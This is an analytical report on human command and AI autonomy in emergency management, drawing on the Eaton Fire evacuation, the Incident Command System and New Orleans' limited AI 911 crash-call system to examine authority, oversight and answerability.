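# Human command and AI autonomy in emergency management: authority, liability and the trust of frontline staff

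## How emergencies are commanded and where AI is used

Emergency management means preparing for, responding to and recovering from disasters and other emergencies. Fire departments, ambulance services, police, dispatch centres, hospitals, utilities and charities all take part. They coordinate their response under command authority, which is the recognised power to set objectives and give binding orders in an emergency, together with the duty to answer for them. Agencies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort calls, forecast where a hazard will spread and draft plans and warnings, and some systems can act without a person approving each step. This raises questions about who should hold authority when AI takes part, who is legally answerable when it causes harm, and whether frontline staff trust it enough to use it. The answers depend on how agencies already run a response.

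### From the first call to the evacuation order

The response to the Eaton Fire, which burned into the Los Angeles suburb of Altadena in January 2025, followed the usual chain of command but under exceptional strain. Los Angeles County's *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (2026), prepared by the consultancy Citygate, reconstructs the night from dispatch logs, phone records, alert records and 14 interviews. It clears the county fire department's commanders of fault, a finding that deserves some caution because the department itself initiated the inquiry. The timeline is more reliable because it rests largely on records from the night.

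The fire started at about 6:15 p.m. on 7 January in a canyon above the town. Dispatchers make the first decisions in any emergency, judging how urgent a call is and which responders to send. The county, the city of Pasadena and the Angeles National Forest had already settled much of this for wildfires in these hills by agreeing that each would send a full response, which tripled the usual numbers. The county's share included seven engines, three helicopters, three hand crews and two battalion chiefs, the officers who take charge of the first crews on the scene. Within an hour about 85 units were on the fire.

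The first county battalion chief to arrive set up a joint command with a Pasadena counterpart, and they decided on a strategy of saving lives and defending houses. An operations chief turned that strategy into instructions, telling all crews at 7:20 p.m. to stay mobile and put life first. At 7:35, the operations chief asked for a law enforcement branch to run the evacuations.

Evacuation orders, which are mandatory, and warnings, which are not, took a different route. The commanders chose the zones, and a field representative of the county's Office of Emergency Management passed the list to colleagues in the emergency operations centre, where the government supports the people running an incident. Staff there prepared and sent the alerts. The first orders went out at 7:26 p.m. for areas east of Lake Avenue, a long north–south street. At about 2:18 a.m. commanders heard radio reports of fire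 moving west and began choosing more zones. The representative relayed them at about 3:00, and the operations centre issued orders for 13 zones west of the avenue at 3:25, an hour and seven minutes after the radio reports.

Satellite data show that the main fire front had crossed the avenue by 5:13 a.m. Some buildings west of the avenue had caught fire well before then, the first confirmed one at 12:55 a.m., according to Los Angeles County's synopsis of an earlier review by the consultancy McChrystal Group. The commanders could see little of this. High winds had grounded all aircraft at 6:45 the previous evening, and aircraft are the usual source of information about where a fire is heading.

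There is still some dispute over what information reached the commanders and when. In the McChrystal review, field staff recalled suggesting shortly before midnight that evacuations extend across the foothills as far west as La Cañada, but command staff did not recall this. Citygate linked the messages from that half hour to a different problem, in Sierra Madre to the east, and McChrystal Group's *Amendment to After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026) followed up on that evidence. According to the Miami Herald, the 911 logs do not make clear what chain of command carried reports from the field to the incident commanders.

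Under the City of San Diego's (2025) written procedure, the incident commander (the person in charge of the response at an incident) or a joint command decides whether to evacuate and whether to issue an order or a warning, while the emergency operations centre assists. According to CDC's *California Mass Evacuation Laws*, state law also allows police officers, sheriffs and local health officials, among others, to close and evacuate an area that a disaster threatens, and an unauthorised person who knowingly enters and wilfully stays commits a misdemeanour. The summary mentions designated state forestry employees but no county fire officers. A fire commander's judgement about where the flames will go is therefore separate from a sheriff's power to close the streets, and an evacuation in practice draws on both.

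McChrystal Group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025) found Los Angeles County's policies "unclear and contradictory" on who decides about warnings and orders. The review's text attributes the first advisory of the night, at 6:48 p.m., to Incident Command, but Citygate attributes it to fire executives who were then at the Palisades Fire, on the coast. An AI tool in this county would be added to a chain of command whose members had not fully agreed on their own authority.

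### The Incident Command System

The joint command that the two battalion chiefs set up comes from the Incident Command System, a standard way of organising a response that American agencies have used since the 1970s. It grew out of a run of California fires in 1970 that killed 16 people and destroyed 700 structures in 13 days. According to FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System*, the agencies cooperated as well as they could, but poor communication and coordination hampered them. Congress approved money for a better design in 1971. FIRESCOPE, a partnership of the US Forest Service with state and local fire agencies in California, agreed common terms and procedures in 1976 and was using parts of the system on real wildfires by 1978. In 2003 the President ordered a National Incident Management System, which a field guide from Informed Publishing (2008)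 describes as a nationwide template for incidents of any cause or size.

The U.S. Forest Service's *Incident Command System (ICS)* lists the failures the system's designers set out to fix. Too many people reported to one supervisor. Agencies had different structures, different words for the same things and incompatible radios, and they hardly planned together. Lines of authority were unclear. The document calls the lack of clear, stated objectives for the incident "probably the worst problem".

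The system's main features address these failures fairly directly. One incident commander sets the objectives, strategy and immediate priorities, and authorises an Incident Action Plan. Everyone else has one supervisor. Each supervisor's span of control, the number of people they oversee, stays small; the Northwest Fire Science Consortium's *Incident Command System* puts the ratio at one supervisor to five people. The structure expands and contracts to fit anything from a small daily incident to a regional disaster. As an incident grows, the commander delegates to four sections. Operations directs the crews, planning collects and maps information and prepares the action plan, logistics finds supplies and transport, and finance tracks costs and claims. A safety officer has the authority to stop unsafe acts.

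When a fire crosses jurisdictional boundaries, it may not be obvious who should be in charge. The agencies then form a unified command, which has no single commander, according to *Unified Command* by the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). They approve one set of objectives together, and each keeps its own authority, responsibility and accountability. Crews therefore have one plan to follow, and a city does not have to surrender its legal powers to a county.

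None of this permanently solved the old problems. After the 2025 fires, FireRescue1 reported on a review that found "significant confusion" over a radio frequency and urged two agencies to train together under a "true Unified Command". McChrystal Group also found that county departments were using outdated technology that kept their information separate.

### Kinds of AI along the chain

Much of the automation in emergency services predates the current wave of AI and works differently. A fixed-rule system follows steps that a programmer wrote in advance. For example, when an operator selects a zone, the software sends a message to the phones in it. Anyone who knows the rule can predict the result. A machine-learning system derives patterns from data, such as many images with and without smoke, and people learn how well it works mainly by testing it. Generative AI, which includes the large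 language models behind chatbots, produces new text, images or sound, and its output can be false even when it is fluent.

Product labels blur these differences. In *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, a RAND Corporation survey of the American market, Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026) count rule-based systems that imitate human experts as one branch of AI. They also find that most mass notification platforms use machine learning to assess risks but still use fixed rules to deliver the message.

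Detection can begin before anyone calls for help. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, describes wildfire sensors that feed into 911 alerting systems, notify call-takers of a possible fire and can share thermal images. HeySoCal's *Investigation finds no fault in Eaton Fire evacuation decisions* (2026) reports that the county fire department has begun piloting satellite imagery from the company OroraTech since the fire.

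Forecasting tools are used once the hazard is known. Technosylva's Wildfire Analyst, one of the products in the RAND survey, simulates how a fire may grow so that officials can decide when and where to order an evacuation. Computer models of fire spread have been in use for over two decades, but according to the investigation for Los Angeles County, they would not have solved the commanders' problem that night. The models work across vegetation but not among buildings, and an analyst must keep correcting them against fresh observations, which nobody could supply with the aircraft grounded. FireGuard, a National Guard programme, tracked the fire's heat by satellite roughly every 15 to 45 minutes, but its maps were not available to the commanders. Better software would therefore have solved only part of the problem, because the information also had to reach the people making the decision.

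In dispatch centres, AI has the largest role on the less urgent lines. CISA reports that Jefferson County, Colorado, has used an AI assistant since December 2022, and that it now processes up to 40 per cent of calls for service on the administrative lines. Charleston County, South Carolina, uses an AI call-taker named Matthew for similar work. On emergency calls, the tools mostly help a human call-taker. Nashville's centre has transcribed calls in real time since June 2024, and in Hamilton County, Tennessee, software detects keywords and alerts a supervisor, who can listen in. CISA describes AI in these centres as decision support, meaning it informs or recommends while a person decides.

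Language models are used higher up the chain of command, where staff have to condense large numbers of messages for commanders. Juvare's AI Assistant answers plain-language questions about operational data, generates briefings and summarises incidents. Other products draft and translate public alerts. Jensen and colleagues caution that a general-purpose model has no access to live official data unless someone connects it, and that it can fabricate content, so people need to check its output before using it for anything consequential.

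Planning agents do more than summarise information. An agent is software that uses AI models to carry out a task in several steps, calling on other tools as needed. In 2024, the US government contractor Leidos and the chipmaker NVIDIA began working on C2AI, a set of agents for command centres. NVIDIA's *Leidos Uses AI Agents to Cut Response Times and Boost Coordination* describes separate agents for video, victim information, resources, response planning and vehicle dispatch, and another for communicating with the human commander.

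In SustainabilityHQ's *Agentic AI Aims to Cut Down Emergency Response Time When Disasters Strike*, Leidos describes how AI agents would help respond to an imagined gas explosion. One agent transcribes the 911 calls, a second routes the transcripts, and a third turns them into incident reports. Others scan street cameras. A planning agent retrieves the relevant doctrine from FEMA or the local agency and proposes a course of action. When embers appear in a collapsed building, it adds a fire truck to the plan and displays the prompt "Affirm plan or provide input for revision." The commander expects the fire to grow and orders another engine and a ladder truck. Crews see the updates in an application that 70,000 government users already have.

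These agents do much of the work that the Incident Command System assigns to the planning section, while the commander keeps the power to approve. The limit on the agents' authority is a little uncertain, because NVIDIA also writes that they can "initiate response coordination" through the crews' application to mobilise teams, without explaining whether approval always comes first. The developers built and demonstrated the system with synthetic 911 calls and simulated accidents, and the companies name no agency that has used it in a real disaster, so their claims of faster response are about what the system is designed to do.

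AI is built into some drones and robots. Skydio sells its X10 drone for "drone as first responder" programmes, in which a department sends a drone to an incident to give crews an early view. Such drones offer live video, thermal imaging and automatic object detection, and some can navigate where satellite positioning fails. They still need suitable weather to fly.

### What is on sale

Jensen and colleagues searched the market between October 2025 and March 2026 and identified 1,179 AI-enabled products from 717 companies. Of the products, 53 per cent are for disaster response, 36 per cent for recovery and 12 per cent for preparedness. About half were built for emergency management or had been used in it. Most of the rest were general tools, such as translation services and meeting assistants, that an emergency office might adapt. Wildfire is the best served of the individual hazards.

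These figures describe the supply of products, and the RAND team found that most state and local emergency offices are still in the earliest stages of adoption. The team did not test how the products perform. It relied almost entirely on public information, much of it from the vendors, and used language models in the search, which favours companies with a strong online presence. An office that buys a product may still be unable to use it, because one in five products depends on another to function and most need a continuous internet connection, which a disaster can cut.

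More than three quarters of the AI products for emergency response help people follow the situation or coordinate and decide. In warnings and evacuations, AI detects threats, models hazards, drafts messages and plans routes, but fixed rules or people still handle most of the work of delivering alerts, issuing orders and moving residents. Coordination among several organisations is one of the areas that the market serves least, even though weak coordination led California's fire agencies to redesign command in the 1970s.

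## What partnership, oversight and autonomy mean

Companies sell AI products for emergency work as assistants, agents, teammates and decision support. A buyer can learn little from these labels about what a system may do without human approval, and one product can fit several of them. A system is easier to describe exactly if we start with the parts of a decision.

### The stages of a decision

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed that designers can automate four classes of function, each to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Older scales gave a whole machine a single rating, from a person doing everything to the machine acting without consulting anybody.

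An evacuation like the one in Altadena involves all four stages. Satellites gather heat readings, a fire-spread model estimates where the flames will go, commanders choose the zones, and software sends a message to every phone in them. The alerting software is autonomous at the last stage, in the narrow sense that nobody approves each message, but it has no part in choosing who must leave. A first-responder drone combines the stages differently. A department chooses where to send it, and the drone may then find its own way, film the scene and pick out objects, while a commander decides what to do about them.

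An action is autonomous if a system takes it without a person approving that particular action. Asking whether a product is autonomous is therefore of little use without specifying the action. Automation at an early stage can also affect later stages. If a forecast leaves out a street, the commander has less reason to evacuate it, even though the decision is still formally theirs.

Some experimental evidence suggests that it matters which stage of a task is automated. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, thirty people ran a simulated control task with different parts automated, and the automation failed several times. They performed best when the machine carried out the actions, but only while it worked. After a failure, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered worse. Automating the selection of options lowered their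 workload and improved their awareness of the situation, but barely improved results.

Simulator results from thirty people are weak evidence for how to design a command post. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and they want researchers to study real operating environments. The stages describe what a system does more reliably than they predict how staff will perform with it.

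Interface's policy brief *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) proposes five levels of autonomy for AI agents. The levels depend on how broad the agent's tasks are, who decides when it acts and how it completes the task, and which outside tools it can use. At the lowest level, the agent does narrow work under substantial supervision by its user. At the highest, it decides and acts with minimal human involvement. The scale is convenient for lawyers, who need to know how much control a user really had, but a single number can hide differences between the stages.

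### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves, as when the Leidos planning agent displays a plan and waits for the commander to affirm or revise it. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can stop it. For example, a drone flies its own search pattern and a pilot can take over. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can stop it before the action takes effect. Some railways brake trains automatically when sensors detect an earthquake, because a driver would react too late.

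These terms also apply to single actions. The Leidos agents transcribe and route 911 calls without human approval, but a person must approve the response plan. A supervisor is on the loop only if they have enough time to notice a mistake and a control that works. If they see a message ten seconds after the system has sent it, they are out of the loop for that message, even if their formal role is to oversee the system.

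Researchers also use "out of the loop" for a person who has lost track of what an automated system is doing. An officer who must approve every recommendation can still be out of the loop in this sense if they know too little about the incident to judge any of them. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a paper on pilots and automated control, warns against turning active controllers into passive monitors, especially when society still holds them responsible for the outcome. It also cites earlier research showing that operators benefit from some awareness of a task even after a machine has taken it over completely.

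When nobody approves each action, people can still exercise authority by setting operating limits beforehand. These limits are the conditions under which a system may act autonomously. They might cover the type of incident, the area, the time of day or the point at which the system must hand over to a person. The system must also be able to detect them. "Only minor injuries" would be a poor limit for software that cannot tell a minor injury from a serious one.

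### Authority, control, knowledge and answerability

Being in charge of an AI system can mean any of four things. Authority is the recognised right to decide. Practical control is the ability to make something happen or stop it. Knowledge is understanding the situation and the system well enough to judge what should happen. Answerability is the duty to explain the outcome and bear the consequences. Command authority, as defined at the start, combines the right to decide with the duty to answer, but an agency's arrangements can separate the two.

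Engineers make similar distinctions. *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation*, by Beller, Flemisch and colleagues, treats ability, authority, control and responsibility as separate concepts for designing such systems. *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, by Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, later added autonomy and accountability. Bouzekri, Canny and colleagues, one of whom works at Airbus, ask designers to decide which functions go to the machine, who has authority and who has responsibility. Ability is broader than knowledge. An experienced fire commander has the ability to direct an evacuation but may lack the facts on a particular night.

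The Eaton Fire illustrates the difference, even though no AI made decisions. In practice, the fire commanders had authority over the evacuation zones, while staff in the emergency operations centre controlled the alerts. Some of the best information about the fire's position was in satellite maps that the commanders could not see. Afterwards the county had to answer to residents and reviewers for all of it.

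If the county had bought software that sent a warning whenever a forecast passed a set threshold, practical control of the first warning would have moved to the software. The vendor would probably have known most about where the forecasts fail, for example among buildings. The county would still have had the authority to set the threshold and the duty to answer for it, though it might have understood the forecasts least.

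### What "partnership" adds to "tool"

*What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) describes a human-AI team as people and AI working interdependently towards a shared goal. A fuller definition, which the paper takes from an earlier review, adds complementary abilities and roles that adapt as the work goes on. Calling a system a partner therefore implies that it and the person pursue the same goal, adjust to each other, and divide the work according to what each does well. Ordinary tools often meet the last condition, as a pump does by moving water better than a person can, so meeting that condition alone does not make a system a partner.

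Kates and Martuscello, in *Keeping humans in the loop*, apply the idea to emergency management under the name "joint cognitive systems". AI agents would process large amounts of data and make predictions, while managers would make decisions, think critically and lead. They also want managers to remain able to do the work by hand, since complex systems fail in unexpected ways. They describe the division of labour clearly but give less detail on how the system would adapt to the manager.

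Disaster research also uses the word loosely. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025) reviews 51 studies and sorts them into decision support, coordination of tasks and resources, trust and transparency, and simulation and training. DisasterResponseGPT, which the review places under teaming, is a drafting tool with a human in the loop. A language model drafts response plans in seconds, and a person validates them. Another system, AIDR, has more of the mutual adjustment that the theory calls for. Volunteers label a few social media posts from a disaster, the model learns from the labels and sorts further posts, and the cycle repeats. AIDR depends on a steady supply of volunteers, who tire of labelling.

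Domfeh and Dancy conclude that AI can speed up decisions and improve awareness of a situation, but that many systems have been tested only on specific types of disaster. Systems also connect poorly with one another, and human oversight of automated planning is still an open problem. The review was meant to exclude purely theoretical work, but some of the papers it covers offer conceptual frameworks with little or no testing, so it is better evidence of what researchers have proposed than of what helps in a real disaster.

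Hughes and Habli reviewed teaming experiments in all fields. Of the 252 papers they read in full, they dropped 111 that used "teaming" for any combination of people and AI without describing the arrangement further. They classified 54 studies from 53 papers by how the members depended on one another, who led and how they communicated. The largest of their five main types, with 18 studies, was the "AI Assistant", in which one AI makes a recommendation and one person makes the final decision. The AI advised others in 32 of the 54 studies and managed others in only two.

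Only five of the papers concerned disaster response, and all five used simulations or games. In one, which came fairly close to a partnership, a robot cleared rubble and entered buildings while a person assessed and treated victims and replaced the robot's battery, and either could carry victims to safety. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings from one type of team carry over to another. Their search covered only papers that used the phrase "human-AI team", so the counts reflect the use of that label more than the full range of practice. Only one of the two researchers screened and coded the papers.

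Joint work does not always produce better results. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people and the machine did significantly worse when they generated options together than when either did so alone.

A critic might argue that a system that cannot answer for its acts cannot be a partner. A human colleague can explain a decision to an inquiry, lose a job or a licence, and owe compensation. An AI system can leave a log, but any penalty falls on its owner, operator or vendor. Calling it a partner may encourage an agency to assign it blame it cannot bear, leaving less for the people who chose to use it.

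However, the definitions that Hughes and Habli discuss describe how members work together and do not require each member to be answerable. A search dog can be part of a rescue team even though its handler is the one who explains why a victim was missed. This seems to justify using the word for shared work, but not for shared command, since the dog has no command. Domfeh and Dancy want future systems to shift control between people and AI "without losing accountability", but they do not say who would be answerable after each shift.

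### The New Orleans crash-call system

The Orleans Parish Communication District (OPCD), which runs the 911 emergency line and the 311 information line in New Orleans, has used AI on some 911 calls since autumn 2023. The system became widely known through an inaccurate Shreveport Times article, *New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls* (Tyler, 2026), which said the agency was testing AI that answered calls "instead of a human". The New York Post, Fox and Newsweek ran similar stories, according to *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (Axios, 2026). The agency objected, and the newspaper published a corrected story on 10 August, *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (Tyler, 2026), which includes the conditions on the system's use.

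OPCD's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026) sets out the conditions under which the AI answers a call. Someone must already have reported a crash, responders must know about it, every call-taker must be busy, and the new call must come from within 200 metres of the crash. The AI then tells the caller they have reached New Orleans 911 and asks whether they are calling about the accident at that location. Any answer other than "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a person. A caller who says yes is told that 911 knows about the accident and to stay on the line if they were involved or can add information. Otherwise, the caller may hang up.

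One press account, GovTech's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI*, leaves out the condition that every call-taker must be busy. The agency's director, Karl Fasold, had already described that condition in NTIA's *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a US government page, so the agency did not invent it for the dispute.

The agency uses the system because a single crash brings in 20 or more calls, as Fasold explained in Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls*. The ordinary queue cannot move a call about a heart attack ahead of them. Fasold estimates that the agency is about 40 per cent short of full staffing, according to GovTech.

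The table divides the system's work by stage. It also draws on the agency's answers to Fox News about what the AI cannot do.

| Stage | What the system does during a call | What people decided in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Reads the caller's location and the list of live crashes, and listens to the answer | Which records it uses and the one question it asks |
| Analysing | Checks the distance and whether the answer means yes | The 200-metre radius and the restriction to crashes |
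| Choosing | Returns the call to the queue or treats it as a repeat report | Anything except "yes" goes to a person |
| Acting | Puts the caller back in the queue or gives the scripted message | The script, and the rule that it cannot end calls, send responders or rate urgency |

The system, which is not a large language model, therefore acts autonomously at all four stages, but only on a very small task. It has none of the mutual adjustment that partnership implies, so it is a tool with some autonomy. It fits awkwardly on Interface's scale, because the lowest levels combine narrow tasks with substantial supervision by the user, and here nobody approves how the system handles each call. Call-takers could hardly watch it live, since it steps in only when all of them are busy. The agency's compliance staff audit its calls, which can improve the system but cannot help a caller who has already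 hung up.

The agency's management has authority over the system, having set its limits, and answers publicly for the results. During the call, the software controls which message the caller hears, and the caller decides when to hang up. Only the caller can see what has happened in the street. According to GovTech, the system does not explicitly tell callers they are speaking to AI, although the voice is obviously artificial. Some callers may not realise how much depends on a one-word answer.

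Suppose a driver passes a second crash 150 metres from the first and assumes the AI is asking about that one. The driver says yes, hears that 911 is aware of the accident and hangs up. The agency keeps a recording, but Fasold told Audacy that such a call does not count as abandoned, "so we don't have to try to call you back". The agency still calls back people who hang up while waiting for a human, as normal, so a driver who wrongly says yes loses a safeguard that the ordinary queue would have provided. Help for the second crash would then depend on another caller, or on crews at the first crash noticing it.

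Human dispatchers also make this mistake. In Northeastern Global News' *911 gets an AI assist* (2026), Stephen Wood, a nursing professor who worked as a helicopter paramedic, recalls dispatchers who mistook a report of a second crash for one that crews were already attending. Someone then wondered why a person would call 20 minutes later, with helicopters already circling, and realized there were two crashes. Wood doubts that AI would notice such a clue. The New Orleans system could not follow up on one anyway, because it asks only one question.

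The agency told Fox News that it reviewed every call from the first three months and found no false positives or false negatives. This is encouraging evidence that the system took the calls it was designed to take, but weaker evidence about mistaken callers. If a caller wrongly answered yes, the call could still look correctly handled unless the reviewers also checked what the caller had seen.

The category "crash" can be misleading. In the Bourbon Street attack of 1 January 2025, a driver struck a crowd of pedestrians. According to GovTech, the AI answered the first two 911 calls before passing them to a person. For about 20 seconds the incident was recorded as a hit-and-run. It is unclear how those calls met the agency's conditions, which require an earlier report of a crash nearby. The city's police also used the category that day, heading their notice "Fatal Traffic Crash" although the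 text described a vehicle driven into a crowd (NOPD, 2025).

Small changes to the limits could make a similar system much riskier. NTIA describes a design for events such as a building collapse, in which every call from the affected area goes to a recorded message with safety instructions while callers elsewhere reach a person. As described, the design would play the recording even to someone trapped in the rubble. New Orleans avoids this by asking a question first and sending every doubtful answer to a human. Fasold, in *OPCD responds to article on use of AI*, writes that the agency will not extend the tool to other kinds of 911 call until it can ensure that the tool works.

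Fasold is comfortable with AI on the 311 line, where a mistake is an inconvenience, but told Axios that someone could die if AI mishandled a 911 call, and "we're never going to take that chance". The agency already takes a small chance, though, because a caller can say yes by mistake. That risk may well be worth taking if another caller with a heart attack reaches a person sooner. Carbyne's *How New Orleans 911 Achieved a 30% Reduction in Redundant Calls* reports that distressed callers got an answer up to 40 seconds faster on average, but Carbyne sells the system, and its case study gives no count of callers who said yes by mistake.

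## The case for keeping command with people

The managers of the New Orleans 911 centre limited their system to asking one question and left dispatching help to their staff. Most people who write about AI in emergencies want larger decisions, such as evacuations, to stay with people too. The fullest statement of this view is SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review by Europe's science academies for the European Commission's emergency coordination centre. Its eight experts found that AI does well at standardised, data-heavy tasks in frequent disasters such as floods and wildfires. They advise against relying on it when the situation is new, local context matters a great deal or the decision involves a moral trade-off.

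Shams, in *Can AI Replace Human Stakeholders in Emergency Management?*, reviewed 27 articles and reports and concluded that AI should assist human authority without replacing it. In FireRescue1's *AI is an assistant, not an automator* (2026), Dan Chuparkoff urges fire service leaders to use AI for routine work and keep judgement, accountability and decisions with people. Carey (2026) reports in *Survey* that 740 emergency communications professionals broadly agreed that AI will never replace human public safety workers.

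The consensus is stronger than the evidence for it. Shams, a doctoral student at Oklahoma State University, found that most of the work was conceptual or relied on simulations. Some of the evidence is also old. The sources on human judgement include a 2006 essay on Hurricane Katrina and a 2011 study of collaboration. These can show that judgement matters in a disaster, but they are too old to show that current AI lacks it. SAPEA's experts worked for less than six months and found no evidence yet on how much human control different uses of AI in a crisis require. The dispatch staff also have an obvious interest in the answer they gave.

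The case therefore depends more on argument than on data. Five arguments come up repeatedly, and improvements in AI would affect them differently. The arguments from novelty and recovery rest largely on what AI systems cannot yet do. The arguments from values and answerability would hold even for a perfect system, while the argument from legitimacy depends on what the public believes.

### Orders that favour some people over others

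An evacuation order can protect one group while putting another at greater risk. If a commander clears a whole town early, frail patients face a dangerous journey, and traffic fills the roads that people nearest the fire need. According to the argument from values, measurement cannot settle how much risk one group should bear for another, and in a democracy that choice belongs to officials whom the public can hold to account. If both claims are right, an AI system should not make that choice, however accurate its forecasts.

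SAPEA gives an example of how a calculation can contain a value judgement. Researchers used the same data to rank the communes of Burkina Faso by social vulnerability in two ways. One method combined indicators that experts had chosen on theoretical grounds, and the other derived the important patterns from the data. Many communes ranked most vulnerable by the first method were among the least vulnerable by the second. There is no objective measure of vulnerability to check either ranking against, so an agency that uses one of them to distribute aid has chosen who comes first, whether or not anyone noticed.

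Fire crews meet the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Human Values for Responsible Decision-Support for Fire Services*, Mioch, Aldewereld and Neerincx describe ten focus groups with 40 Dutch fire service employees about AIDA, a decision aid that the Rotterdam region was still developing. In one scenario, procedure calls for two vehicles at a building fire in the city centre, but AIDA predicts that one will be enough. Sending one would keep the other free for the next emergency but leave the people in this building with less margin for error. A participant objected that sending less "goes against your sense of helping". The results are preliminary, and the staff were reacting to a description of AIDA rather than to using it.

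However, emergency services already make many such choices in advance. The rule that sends two vehicles is a trade-off that no official reconsiders for every call. A county board could decide in public how many unnecessary evacuations it would accept to prevent one death, and an AI system could apply that decision more consistently than a tired commander. Officials would still have made the value judgement, even though nobody approved the individual evacuation order.

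A rule like this only covers the trade-offs its writers foresaw. It may give no guidance about a nursing home whose residents would be in more danger on the road than inside, so someone has to weigh that case afresh. SAPEA's experts also argue that many of the values at stake are too abstract to formalise, and that AI cannot take part in the democratic debate that settles conflicts between them. They cite research that recommends defining a "moral operational design domain", meaning the situations in which a system ought to operate as well as those in which it can.

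Shams gives a different reason for keeping such decisions with people, arguing that AI lacks moral reasoning and empathy. This claim about ability has weakened more as AI has improved. Current language models can set out the considerations on each side of a rationing decision in some detail, and may well raise one that a commander has missed. A better model does less to answer SAPEA's doubt about whether AI has a mandate for such decisions, since even a brilliant adviser has no mandate if nobody elected or appointed them. The argument from values is therefore strong, but it supports human control over the trade-off more than human approval of each order that follows from it.

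### Disasters unlike earlier ones

A system that learns from past events is most reliable when the next event resembles them. The argument from novelty is that serious disasters often differ from past ones, that they depend on local facts no dataset contains, and that experienced people handle both problems better than AI does. People should therefore stay in command, at least when an incident is unusual.

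By the end of 2020, reviewers had examined more than 700 AI models for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its course. According to SAPEA, the data often came from better-off patients, or combined positive cases from one setting with negative cases from another. Hospitals often adopted systems without full validation, and the models performed poorly for groups under-represented in the data. SAPEA adds that climate change is altering the patterns that hazard models rely on, and that models can be overconfident when they are wrong.

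The Dutch fire staff argued that local knowledge matters because a house that is very safe on paper can lose that advantage through later alterations or because of who lives there. Dispatchers also work by the rule that "the caller is always right, until proven otherwise", and one asked what to do if a caller reports a raging fire but the system advises a smaller response.

Progress in AI could weaken this argument more than the other four. SAPEA's own experts report advances in predicting rare tropical cyclones, which AI models traditionally predicted badly. Unlike the forecasting tools that prompted the argument, large language models can read a description of an unfamiliar hazard, compare it with written doctrine and propose a plan without having trained on a similar disaster. The experts wrote in December 2025 that AI could not yet reframe a problem when the first approach fails. They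 cite a 1995 work on how people make sense of events but no test of a language model's ability to reframe a problem. Language models have also improved a good deal since December 2025.

Some evidence even suggests that AI can outperform people with experience of disasters. *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* (Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that makes five decisions in sequence. The first two are whether a social media post is informative and what kind of humanitarian need it concerns. The other three are how severe the damage looks in material from people on the ground, from satellites and from drones. At each step, one AI model gives a confidence score for every option, and a second either picks an option or requests more data. The system was about 39 per cent more accurate than human participants, who made the decisions without the scores.

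This is a weaker challenge to human command than the figure suggests. The participants were victims, volunteers and other stakeholders, and the paper does not describe them as incident commanders. The scenarios used the kinds of labelled posts and images the system had been trained on, and all the posts came from disasters in 2017. The experiment tested the sorting of familiar material, and nobody had to set objectives in a disaster unlike the earlier ones.

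A more lasting reply to the optimists is that unusual disasters give agencies few chances to test a system. An agency needs to know how a system performs in such conditions before handing over command, and even a much better model would start without that record. Human commanders often lack such a record too. At the Eaton Fire, people with long local experience still learned too late that the fire was moving west. The argument gives agencies good reason to move slowly and to let crews on the ground correct or overrule the system, but it does not show that a human commander would do better. It would not apply to a perfect system, which would handle unfamiliar events as well as familiar ones.

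### Whether people would obey

An evacuation order does little good if people ignore it. The argument from legitimacy is that people obey more readily when they think an order comes from a rightful authority, and that they see public officials, but not AI, as rightful authorities. If so, even a correct order would save fewer lives coming from an AI than from an official.

*Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* offers the most direct support. In its two online experiments with 599 residents of China, participants trusted government warnings more than AI warnings, and agreement between the two raised trust further. When the warnings conflicted, people tended to follow the higher-level warning, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it. Cheng's *Building trust in AI during crises* reports surveys in the United States and Britain in which people trusted a crisis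 message more when the sender disclosed using AI, especially if the message stressed human oversight.

Other findings, however, favor AI-written messages. In February 2025, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin ran emergency preparedness advertisements on Facebook, some written by AI and some by people. According to Texas Connect's *AI to the rescue?*, viewers often found the AI-written messages more credible and were more concerned after seeing them, while the human-written ones made people feel safer. That may be the worse result in an emergency, because people who feel safer have less reason to prepare.

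*Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a German experiment in which an AI label on nutrition advice barely changed how readers rated it. Only about 42 per cent of those who read the labelled text reported that it had mentioned a source, so many had probably missed the label. Research on evacuation is no clearer. Conference notes on snurb.info describe one chatbot study that found a weaker sense of fair distribution and, with it, less willingness to evacuate. A second study, with some 190 participants, found no significant results.

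Most of this research is about who wrote a message, while the case for human command is about who has the right to give the order. Residents also may not know who wrote an official alert. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) reports that most agencies do not permit staff to use generative AI, but that experts think many already do. In October 2026, a county emergency manager in Alabama asked a chatbot for a graphic of where high winds from Hurricane Isaias might threaten the coast, and published it. The graphic was wrong, but residents had every reason to treat it as official. Alerts written by people have weaknesses too, because emergency managers tend to use jargon and leave things out.

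Authority may therefore depend more on the office than on who makes the decision. Drivers stop at a red light without asking who switched it. If a county lawfully adopted an AI system to issue orders in its name, residents might obey them as they obey the county's other orders.

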